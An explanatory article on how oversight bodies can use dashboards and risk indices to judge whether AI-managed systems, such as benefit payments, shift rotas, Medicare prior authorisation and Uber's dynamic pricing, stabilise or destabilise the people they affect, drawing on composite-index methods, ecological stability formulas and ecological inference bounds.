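# Can aggregate dashboards and risk indices show whether an AI-managed system is stabilising or destabilising the people it affects?

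## What a dashboard or risk index tells an oversight body

An AI-managed system is a service or operation in which AI makes or steers most of the routine decisions about people, such as how much benefit a family gets, who works which shift, what a customer pays or whether an insurer approves a treatment. The affected people are everyone whose income, care, work or safety depends on those decisions, including people who never use the software. An oversight body (a regulator, board, auditor or legislature) has to judge the system without running it. It can't read every case, so it mostly works from a dashboard, a page of summary numbers updated monthly or quarterly.

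Most numbers on a dashboard are aggregate indices, which each summarise many cases in one number, such as an average, a rate or a total. A composite index combines several indicators into a single score, using weights. Either kind is a "risk index" if its purpose is to track how often a system does harm or how likely it is to do so.

In an invented case, a benefits agency lets an AI set the monthly payments of 100,000 households. The oversight body watches one headline number, the share of payments that are higher or lower than the rules provide for. It is 2%, and the limit is 3%. Of these households, 5,000 have irregular earnings from casual, seasonal or self-employed work, so the amount they are owed can change from month to month.

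### From case records to a green light

A dashboard is built from case records. The record for one household in one month might hold the earnings the family reported, the amount the AI paid, the date of the decision, and any later correction or complaint. The agency marks each payment right or wrong and finds that 2,000 of 100,000 were wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the display turns amber at 2.5% and red at 3%, it shows green this month.

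Even a measure this simple depends on choices about what to count. The agency counts payments, so an error of £5 counts the same as an error of £500. It could instead have reported the share of spending that went wrong, which would be a different number but could equally be called the "error rate".

A composite index needs scaling and weighting as well, because pounds, days and percentages don't add up. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written mainly for people who rank countries, but the arithmetic works just as well for a benefits agency. Scaling puts every indicator on a common range. A popular method called min-max runs from 0 to 100:

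score = 100 × (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

In a country ranking, the best and worst values usually come from the data. A single agency has nobody to rank itself against, so someone has to fix the two end points in advance. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* also tells builders to turn all the indicators the same way round, so that a higher score always means better performance. The formula above takes care of that, since the "worst" cost is simply the larger figure. The index is then a weighted sum:

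index = (w₁ × score₁) + (w₂ × score₂) + … + (wₙ × scoreₙ)

where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the payments agency builds one from cost, speed, accuracy and complaints. The figures are made up, though the 98% accuracy is just the 2% error rate turned round.

| Indicator | This month | Scores 0 at | Scores 100 at | Score | Weight | Adds to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per payment | £4 | £10 | £2 | 75 | 0.2 | 15 |
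| Days to act on a change in earnings | 4 | 12 | 2 | 80 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Payments that are right | 98% | 90% | 100% | 80 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Complaints per 1,000 households | 12 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 0.2 | 14 |

The total is 77. If green starts at 75 and amber at 60, the system is green.

Accuracy counts double here because the designer chose that weight. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever technique produces them, and points out that equal weights are a judgement too. Equal weights would give an index of about 76, which would not change the rating. The end points of the accuracy scale matter more in this case. An accuracy of 90% would be a disaster for a benefits agency, so a stricter designer might give zero points at 95% instead of 90%. Then 98% earns 60 points instead of 80, the index falls to 69, and the rating for the same month's payments turns amber. Builders can show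 this sensitivity by following the handbook's advice to rerun an index under different assumptions and publish the uncertainty along with the score. A weighted sum also lets a good score on one indicator make up for a bad one on another, which the designer may or may not want.

Composite indices are useful to a legislature with forty programmes to watch, because it can follow forty numbers, and notice when one moves, far more easily than several hundred. The handbook lists this among the advantages of composites, but it also lists the danger that they disguise serious failings in some dimensions if their construction isn't transparent.

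### Efficiency, risk and outcomes for people

A dashboard can show measures of efficiency, risk and outcomes side by side. Efficiency measures cover the operation itself, such as cost per payment, days to a decision and cases per member of staff. Risk measures cover how often something goes wrong or how likely it is to, and include error rates, fraud, security breaches and declining model accuracy. Outcome measures cover what happens to people afterwards, such as whether they fall behind with the rent or end up in hospital.

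Of the four indicators in the table, cost and speed are about efficiency, and accuracy is about risk. Complaints are harder to classify because they come from affected people, but only from those who complain. The table doesn't record how households are faring.

Real lists tend to mix outcomes with other measures. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reproduces one such list in its *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, tracks the value of fraud and error, customer satisfaction, the employment rate of disabled people, and the poverty rate in families where someone is disabled. The last two are outcomes in the full sense, although many things besides the department affect them.

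In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, software engineers Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri sort the metrics for a live system into seven kinds: data, model, infrastructure, process, business, user and domain-specific. User metrics cover people's interactions with the system, so they leave out people who are affected by it but don't use it, such as a patient whose doctor files the request. Outcomes for these people would probably have to come under "domain-specific".

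In health care, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* separates a tool's statistical performance from patient outcomes and from whether clinicians use the tool. Its example is a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. The model passed on its main metric, the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that it ranks a patient who returns above one who doesn't. The oversight committee then asked how often the model's high-risk flags were right, and found that most were wrong. Both numbers were correct, but a care team with ten alerts a week needs to know how many of them are likely to be right, and the area under the curve doesn't measure that.

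Outcome measures also take the most work, because someone has to link the AI's output to events weeks or months later. Most health organisations lack the staff or funding to do this comprehensively, according to the IHI, and mostly rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, so their dashboard may well be a spreadsheet.

### Who picks the measures and who supplies the data

Operators often choose the measures by which others will judge them. The University of California, San Francisco's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the hospital system chose measures for AI scribes, which write up notes of medical consultations. A panel rated each candidate measure from 1 to 9 for importance and again for feasibility, and a measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. The procedure is careful, but it can exclude a vital measure that is hard to collect, and the panel's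 listed members were AI officers, informaticists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers, with no patients.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what is most important. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of New York City's mandatory bias audits of automated hiring tools, which cover race, ethnicity and sex. Givens recalled that when advocates asked why disability was missing, they were told it would be too hard to measure.

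The data mostly come from whoever runs the system, because they hold the case records. DWP, for example, uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. New claimants received 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024-25, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's fairness assessment of its own model. The IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, examined whether the model treats nationality as a risk factor. It was reassured by information that DWP shared but could not let the IMA publish in detail.

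Nobody has settled who should monitor deployed AI systems. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and on workshops with more than 250 participants, and "who should do monitoring?" was a recurring question. They divide monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Large-scale impacts are the closest to outcomes for people, and there they found a gap in defining metrics for benefit. For functionality, they found a gap in setting baselines and thresholds, which determine when a dashboard indicator should stop being green.

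### A British error rate and an American quality score

Britain publishes a figure similar to the 2% index, and although the audit behind it isn't about AI, the measurement problem is the same. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 3.2% of what the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent on benefits and State Pension in 2025-26. This is a share of money, not of payments. DWP estimates it by checking samples of cases for five or six benefits each year. For other benefits, it uses an older rate or, if it has never measured the benefit, assumes a rate, typically from a similar one. Without State Pension, where errors are rare, the figure is 6.0%, and the auditor reports both.

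Most of that overpayment is fraud. A wrong decision by the AI in the invented case corresponds to "official error", where the authorities themselves got the payment wrong. They overpaid £1.1 billion and underpaid £1.2 billion this way. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though its own records show the income. The auditor has objected to this since 2018-19. The fraud and error statistics exclude a further £3.7 billion that people missed out on through their own mistakes, which DWP publishes separately. A target of 2.8% by 2028-29 applies to a wider measure that includes the old tax credits, and the National Audit Office warns against confusing the two measures.

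The American scheme does use AI in the decisions. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, launched its WISeR model in six states on 1 January 2026. The model is due to run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Private companies use AI and similar technology to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's coverage rules. A clinician has to review every refusal before it goes out. The company earns a share of the money the refusal saves, unless a resubmission or an appeal overturns it.

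The size of the company's share depends partly on a composite index. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* defines an Aggregate Quality Score as the percentage of available quality points that a company earns. Any score from 85 to 100 brings full pay, 60 to 84 brings 95% of it, and anything lower brings 90%. For example, a treatment might have a benchmark price of $4,000 in a state where Medicare was already denying 10% of such claims as medically unnecessary before the scheme began. CMS takes off the 10%, which leaves $3,600, and the company's quarter of that is $900 at full pay. The company gets $855 with a quality score of 70 and $810 with a score of 50.

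CMS sets the quality measures, the companies submit the data, and CMS audits them. The quality adjustment reflects accuracy and timeliness, and other measures may affect pay in future, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off* reports that CMS will also monitor patients' adverse events, hospitalisations and deaths. For now, then, the scheme bases pay on efficiency and risk, but not on patient outcomes.

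### The question about the 100,000 households

In the invented case, the index is 2% and the limit is 3%. If the checking is sound, the oversight body knows that about 2,000 payments were wrong this month, which is within what it had agreed to tolerate. It still has to determine whether the AI is stabilising or destabilising the households it pays, including the 5,000 with irregular earnings.

Showing that a system is stabilising people requires measuring the same people at least twice. An error rate that stayed at 2% for twelve months would not show that households were stable. An oversight body would need to know whether a family that was struggling in January was more secure by June. A monthly count of wrong payments can't show this because it doesn't follow families from one month to the next.

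The AI system may also not be the cause of a change on the dashboard. Household incomes might become steadier because local employers started offering regular hours, while the AI contributed nothing or even made things slightly worse. To credit or blame the system, the oversight body needs some idea of how the same households would have fared under whatever the agency would otherwise have used.

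## Defining and measuring stability for the people affected

An oversight body that follows the same households from January to June still has to decide what to measure. "Stable" could mean that a household's income is high enough, barely changes from month to month, changes in ways the family can predict, recovers after a bad month, or never drops too low to cover the rent. A system can improve one of these and worsen another, so calling it "stabilising" means little without specifying which one.

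Ecologists also use "stability" to mean several things. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, distinguishes how well a plant community resists a disturbance, how fast it recovers, and how constant it is over time. A community that is stable in one of these ways isn't always stable in the others. *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* gives the example of microbes, whose more species-rich communities coped worse with experimental warming but varied less over time.

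### Five meanings of stability, tried on one household

Suppose one of the 5,000 households with irregular earnings alternates between earning £400 and £1,200 a month. In this invented scheme, the full payment is £1,000 and the agency deducts 50p for every pound earned. If the AI bases the payment on the current month's earnings, the household gets a larger payment in poor months than in good ones. If it uses the previous month's earnings, the larger payment arrives in the good month.

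| Monthly amount | Poor months | Good months | Average | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | £400 | £1,200 | £800 | 0.50 |
| Payment, adjusted at once | £800 | £400 | £600 | 0.33 |
| Income with that payment | £1,200 | £1,600 | £1,400 | 0.14 |
| Payment, a month late | £400 | £800 | £600 | 0.33 |
| Income with the late payment | £800 | £2,000 | £1,400 | 0.43 |

The last column is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. With late payments, income is always £600 above or below its £1,400 average, so the standard deviation is £600 and the CV is 600 ÷ 1,400, or 0.43.

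The simplest definition of stability is an adequate income, measured by the average over a year or the change in that average. The level of income matters a great deal, because a family with a steady £500 a month is still poor. But the average doesn't distinguish prompt payments from late ones. Here it is £1,400 in both cases, and the agency spends the same amount.

Within-person volatility, or how much one person's outcome varies from period to period, does distinguish the two cases. The CV of the household's income is three times as high when the payments come late. Because the CV is a ratio, it also allows a fair comparison between a household on £800 a month and one on £3,000. The agency has to calculate it on the household's income rather than on its own payments, because the payments are equally volatile in both cases and are meant to offset changes in earnings. A flat £600 every month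 would look stable in the agency's accounts but leave the household with a CV of 0.29, twice as high as with prompt payments that vary.

If the rules require the agency to use last month's earnings, every late payment in the table counts as correct, so none of this would show up in the 2% error rate.

Predictability is different from volatility. The household in the table knows that a poor month follows every good one, so it can put money aside. Another household could have the same twelve monthly incomes in random order, with the same CV, and be unable to plan. Predictability can be measured by the size of the forecasting error, for example the gap between what a family expects on the first of the month and what it receives. This measure comes closest to what people need to budget or sign a lease. Its weakness is that it depends on who does the forecasting, because an analyst with everyone's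 records will usually predict better than a family with only its own.

The agency can measure recovery only after a household's income has fallen. If a different household loses some work in March and its income drops from £1,400 to £900, the depth of the fall is 36%, and the recovery time is the number of months until income is back within, say, 5% of the old level. Recovery is a good test of benefits because they exist partly to get people through such months. But analysts can easily get the measurement wrong by leaving out households that haven't recovered yet. Those households have no recovery time, so the average would describe only the households that did recover.

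Finally, the agency can use a worst-served count, which is the number or share of people whose outcome is worse than a stated threshold, such as missing a rent payment. If the household in the table needs £1,100 a month for rent, food and heating, prompt payments keep it above that amount all year, while late ones put it below in six months out of twelve, though its savings might cover the gap. A major advantage of this count is that one family's good month can't cancel another's bad one. It also fits the harm, because a later windfall doesn't necessarily undo an eviction. The drawback is that it includes a household with £1,099 but leaves out one with £1,101, even though they are only £2 apart.

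The threshold count is probably the best headline number for a benefits agency. Volatility is worth reporting alongside it, to identify households that paid the rent this time by emptying their savings.

### The baseline can reverse the verdict

With late payments, the household's income has a CV of 0.43. The system is therefore stabilising compared with no benefit, where earnings alone have a CV of 0.50, but destabilising compared with a flat £600 (0.29) or prompt payments (0.14). All three comparisons use the same household and months.

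Each of these baselines is valid for a different question. A legislature deciding whether to have the scheme should compare it with no benefit, while an oversight body judging the AI should compare it with the likely alternative, such as caseworkers, an older program or a flat payment.

Comparing people with their own past is easier, but the result depends on which period is used and how long it is. Incomes in 2020 were unusual because of the pandemic, so almost any system would look steadier compared with that year. Olivier, Thébault and colleagues (2020), in *Urbanization and agricultural intensification destabilize animal communities differently than diversity loss*, point out that animal populations appear more variable over longer time scales. If the same is true of incomes, comparing six months before a change with two years after it could show a rise in volatility that the change did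 not cause.

A steady improvement can also look like instability. If a family's income rises by £50 a month from £1,000, its CV over the year is 0.14, the same as for the household with prompt payments. Pan, Hautier and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities*, dealt with this problem in plants by also calculating a CV with the long-term trend removed. An agency could do the same, but it would need to report the trend separately, because otherwise a family sliding steadily into poverty would appear stable.

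### How a total can steady while its parts do not

Oversight bodies rarely see incomes household by household. They are more likely to see a total, such as the month's payments or a company's wage bill. Ecologists have an exact formula for how the steadiness of a total depends on its parts, which Thibaut, Connolly and He (2012), in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships*, derived for the combined abundance of several species:

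CV(total) = average CV of the parts × √synchrony

The average weights each part by its share of the total. Synchrony is how far the parts rise and fall together. At 0 the ups and downs cancel out and the total never moves, and at 1 everything moves as one. The definition is:

synchrony = variance of the total ÷ (sum of the parts' standard deviations)²

Because variance is the standard deviation squared, taking square roots in the definition of synchrony gives the standard deviation of the total as √synchrony times the sum of the parts' standard deviations. The sum of the standard deviations divided by the mean of the total is the weighted average CV, so dividing both sides by that mean gives CV(total) = √synchrony × weighted average CV. *Dispersal and metapopulation stability* (Wang, Haegeman and Loreau, 2015) uses the squared version for one species living in several places. The algebra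 doesn't require the parts to be plants or animals, so it works equally well for wages.

Imagine 100 shift workers who each earn £400 a week on average, before and after their employer hands the rota to an AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average CV of a worker's pay | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Typical weekly swing for one worker | £80 | £120 |
| Synchrony | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| √synchrony | 0.3 | 0.1 |
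| CV of the wage bill | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Typical weekly swing in the wage bill | £2,400 | £1,200 |

The total wage bill is now half as volatile as it was, but each worker's pay is 50% more volatile. Anyone looking only at the wage bill would conclude that the AI had increased stability.

This could happen without anyone intending harm. Under the old rota, most people worked more in busy weeks and less in quiet ones, so their pay rose and fell together a little. The AI keeps total hours closer to a budget and moves shifts between people to fit. In the extreme case, two workers swap between 10 and 30 hours a week. Their combined hours are always 40, so synchrony is zero, but each worker's hours have a CV of 0.5.

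The fall in synchrony from 0.09 to 0.01 sounds large, but it takes only a small change in how people's pay moves together. If everyone's pay is equally volatile, then:

synchrony = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between two people's pay. For 100 workers, a synchrony of 0.09 means a correlation of only about 0.08, and 0.01 means no correlation at all.

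The more households a total covers, the more it hides the volatility of each one's income. If the incomes of 100,000 households moved independently, doubling every household's coefficient of variation (CV) from 0.15 to 0.30 would raise the CV of their total income from about 0.0005 to about 0.0009, too small a change to notice on a dashboard. In practice, household incomes aren't independent, because households share seasons, school holidays and employers. The total would therefore move more than that, but its movements would mostly reflect those shared causes.

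Because synchrony can't be above 1, the formula implies that the total can't be more volatile than the weighted average of its parts. If a wage bill has a CV of 0.10, workers' pay has a weighted average CV of at least 0.10. A volatile total is therefore evidence of volatility among the people in it, but they could have almost any level of volatility when the total is steady.

The formula also distinguishes between possible reasons why a total has become less steady. Olivier and colleagues applied it to bats, birds and butterflies at several hundred sites in France. Total numbers were less steady where there was less diversity, mainly because the numbers of different species rose and fell together more. They were also less steady around cities and intensive farms, mainly because each species' own numbers fluctuated more. For a wage bill, the formula would similarly distinguish a slump that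 hit everyone at once from a rota that had made each person's hours more erratic, two problems that call for different remedies.

### The grassland evidence

The biologist Robert May suggested in 1973 that whole ecosystems would be more stable than the populations within them. Strong field evidence came later, from 207 grassland plots in Minnesota where researchers had altered the mix of plants with different doses of nitrogen. Tilman recounts that in plots with more species, total plant mass varied less from year to year, while individual species varied more. During the 1988 drought, some species became more abundant than they had ever been, while others declined.

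The totals were steady mainly because of statistical averaging, which makes a sum of many partly independent quantities steadier than a typical one of them. Averaging doesn't require species to respond to each other or anyone to design it. This compensation played a smaller part, and in most of the fields, competition between species didn't offset the swings any better where there were more species.

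Tilman accepts that other explanations are possible, even after controlling for as many as 20 other factors, because the researchers hadn't directly assigned the number of species to each plot. In *Species richness and the temporal stability of biomass production*, Gross, Cardinale and colleagues later re-analysed 27 experiments in which researchers had set the number of species. In all 15 grassland experiments with data on individual species, those species varied more when they grew alongside more species. Total plant mass was also steadier with more species in the grasslands as a group. Neither effect appeared consistently in laboratory algae.

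Gross and colleagues warn that small populations are harder to measure accurately, and that measurement error looks just like volatility. Likewise, an agency with poor records of households' small, irregular earnings would overestimate how unstable those households are.

Other grassland studies disagree about whether diversity makes individual species less steady. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (2006) again found that it did, while making the ecosystem as a whole steadier. In *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*, the destabilising effect on species faded in the second decade, and *Diversity Promotes Temporal Stability across Levels of Ecosystem Organization in Experimental Grasslands* reports that diversity steadied both the species and the whole. The formula always holds, but the Minnesota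 pattern is only one possible outcome. Whether it has occurred in a particular group of workers or households needs to be checked in that group's own data.

Some of the disagreement is about averaging. Pan and colleagues studied 8,243 plots on five continents and found that plots with more species had less stable populations when they weighted each species by its abundance, but not when they counted every species equally. The choice also matters for people. Suppose a firm has 90 full-time workers on £500 a week with a CV of 0.10, and 10 on-call workers on £100 a week with a CV of 0.80. The average CV is 0.12 when weighted by pay and 0.17 when unweighted. The formula requires the weighted version, which gives the least weight to the lowest-paid workers. An oversight body should ask for both averages, and preferably also for the on-call workers' figure on its own.

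Synchrony can also depend on the number of people measured, which makes it harder to compare workplaces of different sizes. Twenty people whose pay moves independently have a synchrony of about 0.05, and 200 such people have about 0.005, even if their working lives are the same. For this reason, Gross and colleagues built an alternative that averages the correlations between each part (here, one person's pay) and the total of all the others. The result is 0 for any number of independent parts, so it can be used to compare small and large depots.

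### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

Among Uber's British drivers, the average result stayed the same while individual results diverged. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied these drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Through the non-profit, 258 drivers used their legal right to a copy of their data, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

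Uber originally set fares by time and distance and took a fixed commission, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London. Drivers and Worker Info Exchange say the system covered the whole UK by that summer. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It uses the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

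Under the 25% commission, drivers kept 75% of the fare. After dynamic pricing began, their mean share was still 75%, so a dashboard that reported only the mean would have shown no change. But the median was 71%, and only 46% of drivers averaged 75% or more. Drivers got less than half the fare on some trips, and the mean stayed at 75% partly because on other trips they got more than the passenger had paid.

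Averaging the driver's percentage of each fare can also overstate their share of total fares. If a driver gets £9 of a £10 fare and £24 of a £40 fare, the percentages are 90% and 60%, which average 75%, but the driver has received £33 of £50, or 66%. Binns and colleagues found this pattern at Uber, which took a larger percentage of higher fares. The money left for Uber after paying the driver, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip, a 38% increase. The first figure covers January 2020 to February 2022 because the data lack usable fares for the year just before the change, so the baseline is older than it should be and includes the pandemic.

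### Hourly pay, waiting time and new drivers

The study reports several falls in hourly pay, all before costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Who and what counts | Year before | Year after | Change | Adjusted for inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% | Yes |
| All drivers, pickup and trip time only | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% | Yes |
| 114 continuing drivers | £18.52 | £17.07 | −8% | Not stated |

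The first two rows differ only in what counts as work. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, counted all the time a driver is logged in and available, whereas Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. Dynamic pricing came with a small fall in hourly pay on Uber's definition but a large one on the tribunal's, because drivers were spending more time waiting. In most months since 2023, they have waited longer than they have carried passengers. Dividing hourly pay on the tribunal's definition by hourly pay on Uber's suggests that the share of available time drivers spent driving to passengers or carrying them fell from roughly 60% to 53%.

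Uber's definition also misses much of the instability in pay because it leaves out waiting time. When demand collapsed in 2020, pay per hour of available time varied more than pay per hour of driving, because drivers spent more time waiting unpaid.

The third row comes from panel data, which follow the same people over time. The panel contains the 114 drivers with records for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

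Binns and colleagues write that pay fell further in the panel than among all drivers. The printed figures seem to show the opposite, with a fall of 8% in the panel and 14% among all drivers, but they may not be comparable. The all-driver figures are adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, while the panel figures don't come with a stated price basis. If the panel figures are unadjusted and prices rose by, say, 10% between the two years, the earlier £18.52 becomes £20.37 in the later year's money and the fall is 16%. That would fit the researchers' claim, but the two falls can't be reliably ranked without knowing the basis. The number of drivers who lost pay is more reliable. Because prices were rising, any driver whose pay fell in cash also lost in real terms, so at least 93 of the 114 were worse off whether or not the figures are adjusted.

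The two groups of drivers in the study earned similar amounts before the change and then moved apart, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Part of that divergence is automatic, because the researchers sorted drivers by whether their pay had gone up or down. Sorting doesn't explain the split of 93 to 21, since random ups and downs around an unchanged level would have produced something closer to half and half. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours or experience, but drivers who did the same or better accepted somewhat more of the jobs they were offered.

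Binns and colleagues explain that continuing drivers did worse than the average because drivers who joined after the change earned higher rates, which raised the all-driver figure. In an invented example, 80 of 100 drivers earn £20 an hour and 20 earn £15, so the average is £19. The 20 low earners quit, the other 80 drop to £18, and 20 newcomers start on £21. The average falls by only 40p, to £18.60, although every driver who stayed has lost £2 an hour.

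### Could drivers predict their pay?

To test predictability, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and checked how well it predicted pay in another year. The model used more than 60 facts about each trip, including its distance, duration, day and time. They scored it with R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect, 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average, and negative when they are worse.

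| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

The model trained on 2022 data was useless for predicting pay per trip in 2023. Yet after a year of dynamic pricing, pay per trip was as predictable as ever, at least for someone with pooled data from many drivers. The researchers accept that drivers may gradually relearn what to expect from a trip if the system stays the same. The algorithm therefore looks chaotic against a 2022 baseline but orderly against a 2023 one.

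Other results in the same test make the break harder to interpret. A model trained on 2019 scored −0.05 on 2020, when the pandemic arrived, so prediction can fail without any change of algorithm. A model trained on 2019 also scored 0.83 on 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dynamic pricing made all older knowledge worthless. The study doesn't explain this. Something peculiar to the 2022 data, and not only the new pricing, may have caused the enormous negative score.

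The test also covers only how well the model predicts pay for a trip whose length and time are already known. Drivers also want to know how many trips they will get on a given day and how long they will wait between them. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, Sharp describes a London driver, Mehmet, who can no longer plan a week's income and says "Now I am leaving it to fate." His account is evidence about weekly income, which the test didn't cover. Sharp's summary of the Oxford study, that "predictability collapsed", is too strong given the score for 2024.

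### How far the Uber findings go

The 258 drivers are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. They volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. The sample has a similar share of men to the wider workforce but is somewhat younger.

The study has no control group either. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. The title of the University of Oxford's press release for the study, *Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off*, is a causal claim that the design can't support. The variation in drivers' share from trip to trip can be attributed to dynamic pricing, because it comes directly from how the new pricing works.

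Uber rejected the findings. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company said that it did "not recognise the figures", that some claims were "totally false", and that drivers see what a trip could pay before they accept it. It also said that its average percentage had been stable for several years but could vary by week and by driver. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), it added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March, more than in the same period a year earlier.

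Most of this is compatible with the study. A stable average with variation between drivers is close to what the researchers found. Total earnings can rise because there are more drivers or because they work longer, even while hourly pay falls. Uber has data on all its drivers, so it could settle much of the argument by publishing hourly pay, including waiting time, for a panel of them.

### Who stays in the panel

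The panel of 114 Uber drivers includes only people who kept driving for two years, so it excludes anyone who quit because the pay had become too low. The panel understates the damage if the worst-hit drivers left, but it may overstate the damage if drivers left because they had found something better.

The benefits agency would face the same difficulty. A family might leave the scheme because someone found a steady job, or because the AI wrongly closed its claim. In both cases the household disappears from the payment records, so an agency that follows only current claimants can't tell which happened. It should choose which households to follow at the start, keep following those that leave, and record why they left. It should put new claimants in a new sample and report their results separately.

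Losing track of even a modest number of families can make the result very uncertain. Suppose the agency tries to follow all 5,000 households with irregular earnings and loses contact with 500 during the year. Of the 4,500 it can still reach, 400, or 9%, have missed a rent payment. The true share among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 500 missed a payment, to 18%, if all of them did.

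## What an average within its limits can and cannot rule out

Assuming the best and then the worst, as with the families the agency couldn't reach, also shows how far one group's error rate could be from an overall rate of 2%. If the agency doesn't know which households received the month's 2,000 wrong payments, the 5,000 households with irregular earnings could have received none of them or all of them, so their error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If the index rose to its 3% limit, their error rate could be as high as 60%.

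### How badly a group can fare inside a low average

An overall rate is the average of the rates in its groups, weighted by their size:

overall rate = (group's share × group's rate) + (others' share × others' rate)

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this the accounting identity. It is plain arithmetic, so it holds for any data. The others' rate can't be below zero, and when it is zero the group accounts for every error:

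highest possible group rate = overall rate ÷ group's share

If the division gives more than 100%, the ceiling is 100%.

| Group's share of payments | Highest possible rate, index at 2% | Highest possible rate, index at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 6% |
| 25% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% |

If the average error rate is low, the rate for a large group must also be low. With the index at 2%, the 95,000 households with regular earnings can't have an error rate above 2.1%. But the index can't rule out any error rate for a group that receives 2% of the payments or less, because all of that group's payments could be wrong.

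A very tight limit can protect small groups too. To be sure that no group making up 5% or more of households has an error rate above 10%, the oversight body needs an index of 0.5% or lower (10% × 5%). That is a demanding target for a benefits agency. The same guarantee for a group of 500 households would require an index of 0.05% or lower. Both guarantees cover only what the index counts as an error.

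An average that breaches its limit is more informative than one that stays within it. If 4% of all payments are wrong, at least one group must have an error rate of 4% or more, however the payments are grouped.

The sociologists Duncan and Davis published the general method in 1953, for analysts who have totals from many districts. Suppose the agency's northern office pays 50,000 households, 4,500 of them with irregular earnings, and gets 500 payments wrong. The southern office pays the other 50,000, only 500 of them with irregular earnings, and gets 1,500 wrong. Irregular earners in the north can have received at most 500 wrong payments, because the office made only 500. Those in the south can also have received at most 500, because only 500 such households live there. The worst case across both offices is therefore 1,000 errors among 5,000 households, or 20% instead of 40%.

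*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Duncan–Davis bounds are "sharp", which means that every value in the range fits the published totals. No calculation on the same totals can narrow the bounds without more data or an extra assumption.

In practice the range is often too wide to be much use. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) says the bounds need no assumptions about how the data arose but are generally wide, and *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) got very wide bounds on gaps in pass rates. When Elzayn and colleagues used county totals to compare Covid vaccination among American Democrats and Republicans, the plain bounds couldn't rule out equal rates. Adding the assumption that local conditions amplify any difference between individuals narrowed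 the range for the gap by about 67%, and put vaccination at 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans. But the researchers used individual health records for about a million people to check that the assumption was plausible, and an oversight body that could get such records for benefit claimants would have less need of the bounds.

### The ecological fallacy

Comparing places to avoid the wide bounds can be badly misleading about who suffers the errors. The offices with the most irregular earners may also make the most errors, even if those errors fall mostly on other people. Researchers call the mistake of inferring individual patterns from group patterns the ecological fallacy.

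Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate this with the 1968 US presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in the counties with the most Black residents, but his support came from white voters, who backed him more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black. In a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they had chosen Wallace. Someone who saw only the county totals could wrongly conclude that Black voters preferred him. In neighbouring South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents.

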